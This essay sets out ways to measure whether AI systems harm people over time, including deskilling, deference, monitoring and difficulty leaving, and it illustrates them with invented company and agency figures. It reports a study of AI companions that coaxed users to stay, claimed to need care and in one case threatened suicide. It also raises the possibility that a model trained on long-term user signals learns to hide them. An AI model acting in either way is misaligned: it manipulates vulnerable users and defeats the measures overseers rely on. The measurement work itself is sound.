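If the route planner rarely fails, it will probably save drivers time overall, even if they are out of practice when it does fail. The company should still keep a log of failures, including days when the planner is slow or an update has changed how it behaves. A failure also affects every driver at once, so nobody can ask a colleague whose planner still works. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

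The ability to spot mistakes is harder to give up safely, because people may need it to check the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes research in which AI helped people while they used it, but their accuracy on new items without it, tested right afterward, declined over several weeks. The company could give its drivers 20 route plans a year, five of which contain a closed road, a low bridge or an impossible delivery time, and count how many of the five the drivers find.

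Drivers may not be worse off even if that score clearly falls. Suppose the planner used to produce five faulty plans a year for each driver, and drivers caught 80 per cent of them, so one got through. If drivers now catch only 40 per cent, three get through. But if the planner has also improved and makes only one faulty plan a year, an average of 0.6 get through, which is fewer than the original one. The company has to report both the drivers' score and the planner's error rate, and look separately at the faults that could kill someone.

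Freedom to leave is the condition companies have most reason to undermine. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and collected chat records from most of them. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when a user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers found participants through online forums and public posts, so the study shows what some products do but not how many users are affected.

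An auditor can measure how hard it is to leave an AI companion without asking users how they feel. She can open test accounts, try to leave, and record how many steps it takes, whether she can take her data with her and what the AI writes when she says goodbye. She can also follow users who say they want to stop and count how many have stopped a month later. Many people fail to cancel other subscriptions too, so she needs a comparison group, such as people who want to give up a music service at the same price. If 70 per cent of the music subscribers stop and only 40 per cent of the companion users do, something is making the companion harder to give up. It may be the product's design or the users' own attachment, and the test accounts would help to tell which.

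At work, autonomy depends on whether people can refuse the AI without being worse off. A driver who is allowed to switch off the route planner isn't free to do so if that means missing targets the company set with the planner in mind. The company could give a random group of drivers the old targets for a month and count how many switch the planner off.

### Count how often people overrule wrong advice

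People can also lose autonomy by handing decisions over to an AI, even if they keep all their skills. How often they overrule it is an ambiguous measure of this, because a low rate could mean that they defer too much or that the advice is good, and a high rate could mean that they are too distrustful. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes both automation bias, in which doctors defer to an AI even when their own judgement is better, and algorithm aversion, in which they distrust it, often after seeing it make a mistake.

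The table shows how one overall rate can have two very different causes.

| | First year | Third year, better planner | Third year, weaker judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that is wrong | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Wrong advice that drivers overrule | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Right advice that drivers overrule | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All advice that drivers overrule | 15% | 12% | 12% |

In both versions of the third year, drivers overrule 12 per cent of the planner's advice, down from 15 per cent. In one version, drivers judge the advice as well as before, but the planner makes fewer mistakes. In the other, drivers let through far more of its mistakes. The company can tell these apart only if someone independent works out which advice was wrong, including advice that drivers followed without trouble.

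In a more revealing test, the driver chooses a route, sees the AI's suggestion and then makes a final choice. She has deferred wrongly if she switches from a good route to a bad one, and been stubborn if she keeps a bad route when the AI offers a good one. Her first choices also measure her unaided skill, which the company can compare from year to year. The test shows what drivers can do, but committing to an answer first may make them think harder than they normally would, so the company also needs records of what they do on an ordinary day. It should plant wrong advice only in exercises, because in live work that advice could send a van under a low bridge.

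Researchers can't mark decisions about values right or wrong, such as whether a driver reports a colleague who drinks or turns down a shift to see her children. They can still measure how far the AI sways such decisions by borrowing the design that Cheng and colleagues used. They would give volunteers a realistic dilemma and randomly assign which side the AI argues for. Suppose 60 per cent of people would report the colleague when the AI favours it and 45 per cent when the AI opposes it, a difference of 15 points. If the difference is 40 points among similar people after three years of daily use, the AI has gained a great deal of influence over them.

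That could be reasonable if the AI had earned their trust. The researchers could also vary the quality of its arguments, giving some people a relevant reason, such as the danger to other road users, and others only a confident verdict. People who are using their own judgement should respond much more to the reason than to the verdict. If long-term users respond equally to both, while new users and people in a holdout group do not, the long-term users are probably deferring to the AI without weighing its reasons. They may be happy to do so, and would probably give its answers a thumbs up.

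## Put the measures together in a monitoring plan

A test for blind deference to an AI would miss lost skills, intrusive monitoring and most other harms. An organisation that wants to know whether a system is harming people has to use several measures at once and include enough people to trust the results. The delivery company has too few drivers for that, but a large public agency would have enough.

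Suppose an agency that decides disability benefit claims has 11,000 caseworkers, 25 in each of its 440 offices. It buys an AI system that monitors their work, summarises the evidence in each claim and recommends a decision. It gives the system to 10,000 caseworkers now and to the other 1,000, the holdout group, three years later. The agency and its figures are invented.

The agency picks the 40 holdout offices by lottery. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, published by the UK government for its own departments, includes this kind of randomly staggered start among its options and lets evaluators choose whether to randomise people or sites. The agency randomises offices because, if it randomised caseworkers, those without the system could ask a colleague in the same office to run a claim through it.

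### Choose the standards and record year 0

The agency relies on caseworkers to catch the system's mistakes, so it judges harm mainly by capability, meaning whether they can still find errors in a claim by themselves. It applies the rights standard to the monitoring. It also measures how staff feel and which way of working they choose, but it decides in advance that contentment can't offset a loss of capability. Claimants can be harmed too, so it tracks wrong decisions.

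| Measure | Year 0, before staff hear about the system | Years 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided test | Caseworkers look for 50 planted errors in old claims | A new set of claims, with some repeated from year 0 |
| Survey | Satisfaction with work, and vignettes | The same, plus a then-test and questions on whether staff want more control over the monitoring and expect to get it |
| Complaints | Number, subject and time needed to file one | The same, with old and new complaints shuffled and graded together |
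| Audit of decisions | A panel re-decides 1,000 closed claims without knowing who decided them | The same, without knowing whether AI helped |
| Audit of monitoring | What a manager can find out about one caseworker in an hour | The same, plus what managers looked at and why |
| Exit offer | None | 500 users, picked at random, may work without the system for a month, on the old targets |

Measurements in year 1 should capture the first reaction, and those in year 3 should show whether it has faded. The unaided test is a withdrawal test that lasts one morning. The agency selects participants at random and runs the test during paid working hours, because a call for volunteers would probably miss the people who depend on the system most.

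A plan for measuring surveillance can easily increase surveillance. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) gives audit logs as an example of a measure that improves accountability but creates privacy risks. To limit privacy risks, the agency has a university hold the individual test scores and shows managers only group averages.

### How many people to test

The usual formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups is

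n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of their scores, and δ is the smallest difference the study needs to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of δ.

The agency scores the unaided test as the percentage of errors found, and the standard deviation is 15 points. It decides that a loss of 3 points, or 1.5 more missed errors out of 50, would matter. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 225 / 9 = 392 people per group. Detecting a loss half that size would take four times as many people.

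That figure assumes ideal conditions, so the agency adjusts it.

| Adjustment | Invented assumption | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | Independent people, no dropouts | 392 |
| Colleagues resemble each other | Differences between offices account for 2% of the variation, so multiply by 1 + 24 × 0.02 | 580 |
| Dropouts | 30% have left or refuse the test by year 3, so divide by 0.7 | 829 |
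| Other AI tools | A fifth of the holdout group use one anyway, so divide by 0.8² | 1,295 |
| Year 0 scores | They correlate at 0.6 with later scores, so multiply by 1 − 0.6² | 829 |

The measure in the fourth row is the most expensive. If a fifth of the holdout group lose the same skill by using a chatbot of their own, a true loss of 3 points shrinks to a gap of 2.4, and the agency needs many more people to detect a smaller gap. Adjusting for each person's year 0 score reduces the number needed by as much as the smaller gap raises it. The agency tests all 1,000 people in the holdout group and 1,000 randomly chosen users, which leaves some room for error.

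Testing extra people makes up for the number of dropouts, but not for any bias in who drops out. The agency should compare the year 0 scores of those who stayed and those who didn't, and ask people who resign to take the test in their last week.

### Read the results together

After three years, the invented agency has these results. The two groups were level on every measure in year 0.

| Measure | Users, year 0 | Users, year 1 | Users, year 3 | Holdout, year 3 |
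|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with work, out of 10 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Complaints about monitoring or workload, per 1,000 staff | 40 | 90 | 35 | 41 |
| Errors found without AI | 70% | 69% | 65% | 70% |
| Wrong decisions in real claims | 10% | 8% | 7% | 10% |

A manager who saw only satisfaction and complaints would conclude that the launch was rough and that staff had since recovered. That seems right as far as their feelings go. In the then-test, both groups now rate their year 0 satisfaction at about 6.9, which shows no sign of rescaling. The share of users who want more control over the monitoring has also fallen, from 60 per cent in year 1 to 30 per cent, which resignation wouldn't explain.

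But users find 5 points fewer errors by themselves than the holdout group does. With 700 people left in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 6.5 points, so even the low end exceeds the agency's limit of 3. The real loss may be nearer 6 points, because some people in the holdout group were using other AI tools.

Claimants still get better decisions, because the system catches more errors than caseworkers no longer catch. Even if it breaks down on 5 of the 250 working days in a year, and 12 per cent of decisions on those days are wrong, the error rate for the whole year rises only from 7 to 7.1 per cent. The lost skill would matter more if the system misjudged everyone with a particular rare illness, because caseworkers who are worse at checking might miss that mistake for months. The agency should report both the loss of skill and the improvement in decisions,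 and audit claims involving rare illnesses separately.

Other results would have pointed to other explanations.

| Explanation | Satisfaction | Complaints | Errors found without AI | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation with a hidden loss | Dips, then recovers | Rise, then fall | Clearly below the holdout | Feelings recover but the skill doesn't |
| Adaptation without loss | Dips, then recovers | Rise, then fall | Close to the holdout | The audits find no loss either, and users who know both ways of working are happy with the system |
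| Rescaling | Flat | Any pattern | Any pattern | Users now rate year 0 higher than they did at the time, and the holdout group doesn't |
| Resignation | Flat or low | Fall | Any pattern | As many users want change as before, but fewer expect it, and many accept the exit offer |
| Real improvement | Rises above the holdout | Fall | Level with the holdout or above it | The audits find fewer problems than in year 0 |

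These can occur together. A caseworker might rescale her satisfaction and lose skill in the same year, so the agency should check each row rather than stop at the first that fits.

If few people accept the exit offer, those who decline may like the system, or they may no longer be able to manage without it. To help distinguish these explanations, the agency can compare the unaided scores of those who accept and those who decline. If those who decline find far fewer errors than they did in year 0, and those who accept find as many as they did then, some of the refusals probably reflect dependence.

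### How the plan can break down

People in the holdout group may start using AI. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that staff may use AI through personal accounts even when their employer provides an approved tool, and that organisations often can't see this happening. The paper draws on the views of more than 250 participants in workshops run by NIST, the US standards agency. If using AI lowers a caseworker's score from 70 to 64, and 60 per cent of the holdout group use it, that group will average 66.4. The measured loss will then be 2.4 points instead of 6. A fall in the holdout group's score since year 0 would be a sign of this, and an anonymous question about AI use would help to confirm the cause.

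People in the holdout group also know that the system is coming, and may stop practising a skill they expect to lose. The agency can keep testing them after they get the system. If their scores then fall as the first users' did, the original gap is less likely to be due to chance differences between the two groups of offices.

Measurement is harder when a whole society has changed. The agency's holdout group measures only the effect of the agency's own system. Both groups read news that AI helped to write, and both take on recruits who used chatbots at school. If that has lowered everyone's score by 4 points, the gap between the groups stays at zero. The agency could detect the decline only by repeating the claims from year 0, and even then it couldn't tell whether AI was the cause. Researchers would have to compare regions or countries that adopted AI later, and those places will differ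 in other ways too.

This can happen quickly. In a hypothetical case from the UK guidance, 300 medical practices try an AI system for patients with chronic lung disease, and a year later every practice in England has it. The evaluators start work a year after that. They have no baseline of their own and nobody left to randomise, so they must rely on records the health service collected for other purposes.

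A measure also tends to stop tracking what it once did when people are under pressure to change the result. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants raised this problem, known as Goodhart's law. If the agency ties managers' bonuses to the unaided test, managers will drill staff on the kinds of error it contains. Scores on those errors might rise from 65 to 80 per cent while scores on other kinds stay at 62 per cent. The agency should not tie bonuses to the test, and should include some unfamiliar errors in it every year.

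AI developers face the same problem. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal et al., 2026) proposes using signs of long-term change in users, such as lost cognitive skill, as feedback for training models. That could make models better for people, but a model might also learn to produce conversations in which the signs don't appear. Developers who try this need a test of users that isn't used in the training.

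Tests also become less reliable as benefit rules change and staff share the answers. A leak is likely if the holdout group suddenly improves on the repeated claims but not on the new ones. When the agency replaces the test, it should give the old and new versions to the same people in the same month. If they score 70 on the old version and 67 on the new one, the new one is 3 points harder, and the agency can add 3 points to later scores to make them comparable with earlier ones.

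Finally, people's values can change for good reasons. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users' goals shift over months as they age and their circumstances change. By year 3, caseworkers may not care whether they can still write a decision letter from scratch, and claimants may find the AI's letters clearer. The agency can take letter-writing off its list of capabilities, but it should keep publishing the score and give the date and reason for the removal. If it proposes the removal only after the score has fallen, readers should be suspicious.

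### When "people have adapted" explains everything

The most serious danger is that people will use the idea of adaptation to dismiss any evidence against a claim of harm. A critic who is certain that the system harms caseworkers can explain every result that way. If satisfaction falls, the critic can say the system caused the drop, and if it recovers, that caseworkers have adapted to the harm. If complaints stop, the critic can say caseworkers are resigned. If they say they prefer the new system, the critic can call their preferences adaptive, and if they do well in the unaided test, the critic can claim that the system damaged some skill nobody tested.

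Since no result could count against the critic's view, none of these results supports it. Suppose flat satisfaction in year 3 is 80 per cent likely whether or not the system has done lasting harm. Finding flat satisfaction then doesn't change the odds of harm. Adaptation can explain why a survey would miss a harm, but it isn't evidence that the harm exists. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the 5-point gap in the unaided test, which would almost never arise by chance.

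A defender of the system can make the same mistake when explaining bad results. They might say that satisfaction fell because users now expect more, that complaints rose because the complaints desk improved, or that caseworkers no longer need a skill they have lost. Each explanation is sometimes true, but it needs evidence other than the result it is meant to explain away.

The remedy is to write down in advance what would show no harm. For the unaided test, the agency commits to recording no loss that matters if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is below 3 points, harm if the whole interval is above 3, and an undecided result otherwise. By year 3 the interval extends about 1.5 points either way, so a gap of 1 point would count as no loss that matters, a gap of 2 as undecided and a gap of 5 as harm.

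This rule also stops a company from clearing its product with a study that is too small. With 50 people per group, the simple interval extends almost 6 points each way, so a gap of 4 points would not be statistically significant and the company could announce that it had found no evidence of harm. Under the agency's rule, the result would be undecided. If the formula's ideal conditions hold, a study with 392 people per group has an 80 per cent chance of clearing a harmless system, so the calculation is fair to the vendor as well as to critics.

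The agency should set a limit for each of its other standards. For the experience standard, for example, it might require that users' satisfaction, after any correction for rescaling, be no more than 0.2 points below the holdout group's. The audit of monitoring passes only if managers used the records for the purposes staff agreed to.

Anyone who claims that people have adapted should say what adaptation would look like. People should be distressed at first, unless they didn't notice the change. New staff who have worked elsewhere without monitoring should mind it more than long-serving staff do. People who spend a month away from the system should mind it again, at least briefly, when they return. If the agency surveys a few hundred users every month in the first year and satisfaction never dips, there was probably no distress to fade, and the critic needs a different argument.

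After a clear result, the critic may reply that three years is too short or that the agency tested the wrong skill. Either could be true, since a gradual loss of moral judgement, for instance, might take longer to show. But these are new claims, so the critic should name a new measure, a size of loss and a date by which it should appear. Otherwise the agency could keep testing until it finds an apparent harm by chance. If it checks 20 outcomes that are unrelated to each other and unaffected by the system, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

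If the agency fixes its measures in advance, it may overlook a harm that nobody expected. For such cases, the UK guidance suggests outcome harvesting, in which evaluators collect evidence of any change and then work backwards to see what contributed to it. The agency could collect this evidence by interviewing caseworkers. It should use what it hears to choose measures for the next round, not as proof that the system caused a harm.

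An objection based on rights, for example that an employer shouldn't log every page a caseworker opens, doesn't depend on any of these results. The critic shouldn't present it as a measured injury, and the agency shouldn't dismiss it for lack of one.

### What current frameworks ask for

The UK guidance is the closest of the current official frameworks to this plan. It accompanies HM Treasury's *The Magenta Book*, the government's handbook on evaluation, and calls for an early baseline, a comparison group and repeated evaluations. It also recommends considering whether users might come to rely on a tool too much. But some of its hypothetical examples depend on people noticing and reporting a harm.

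In one example, an AI system flags possible fraud in grant applications. Officers with the system reject 10 per cent of about 20,000 applications, and officers without it reject 5 per cent of a similar number. Rejected applicants in the two groups appeal, and win, at the same rate. The same rate among twice as many rejections means twice as many successful appeals. If 3 per cent of rejected applicants win, that is 60 people instead of 30, before counting eligible people who never appealed. The equal rates are therefore not good evidence for the guidance's conclusion that the system didn't lead officers to reject more legitimate applications. An independent panel that re-decided a random sample of rejected applications would give a much better estimate of how many legitimate applications were rejected.

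In another example, civil servants with an AI tool write briefing notes in 3 hours 15 minutes on average, compared with 4 hours 55 minutes for those without it. An expert panel scores the notes at 80 and 81 per cent for accuracy and quality. The use of an independent expert who doesn't know which notes had AI help is a strength of this design, but nobody tests whether the civil servants can still write a good note without the tool. A third example judges a government chatbot mainly by user satisfaction and calls to a helpline. Both figures would improve if users believed wrong answers, so the accuracy tests, which the example leaves to a separate team, are essential.

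European law requires less measurement. Under *Article 27* of the EU AI Act, public bodies must assess how a high-risk AI system might affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks, the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints, and update the assessment if they consider that any of this has changed. The article doesn't require a baseline measurement, a comparison group or a follow-up on a fixed date. An agency that has got used to its own monitoring may believe that nothing has changed. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). Agencies therefore still have time to record a year 0 for systems they haven't yet introduced.

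Many organisations use checklists, such as the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, on which Prégent and Grinbaum built their training course. They acknowledge the criticism that checklists encourage a "tick-box" approach, so they have trainees debate which issues matter most and what to do about them. These debates should produce better judgements before launch, but an agency still needs measurements to find out whether those judgements were right.

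*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models directly instead of relying on users' reports. Ten models took part in 48,540 simulated conversations, and an AI judge scored the models on 809 metrics, such as whether a model helps a student reason or just gives the answer. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1 per cent. The majority view of human experts matched the judge's in 83 per cent of the cases they reviewed.

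Nobody can get used to a harm in a simulation, so adaptation doesn't distort these scores. The agency could use them to compare versions of its system before an upgrade, as long as it kept the same judge. But each conversation lasts only six turns and the user is another AI model, so the agency can't use the scores to tell whether a caseworker loses skill over three years. Trials with real people typically last only weeks, according to Mitchell and colleagues, who also warn that participants drop out and may behave differently because they know researchers are watching.

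Other proposals try to measure wellbeing over a longer period. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* recommends judging AI advice by delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. These measures are better than a rating at the end of a conversation, but people's reports of both can still adapt. A woman who has scaled down her ambitions will report good progress and little regret. Researchers should record her goals before she starts using the system and judge her progress against those as well as her current ones. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) covers much more, from physical and financial to spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and offers its indicators as representative, not definitive. That flexibility suits a general framework, but an agency using it would have to choose its indicators before launch and keep them fixed.

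Rao and colleagues list the lack of agreed metrics for benefits to people as a gap in current monitoring, along with the burden of tracking systems over long periods. One workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore automated feedback requests, or answer them only when they are unhappy. An agency that relied on pop-up surveys could therefore overstate discontent at first and miss the harm later, once people no longer minded.

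There is also little research to draw on. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI's effects on human wellbeing, found mainly through searches that ended in 2024. More than half were conceptual and only 28 per cent were quantitative. Very few looked at people's cognitive abilities or at how they felt about their lives, the two things the agency most needs to compare.
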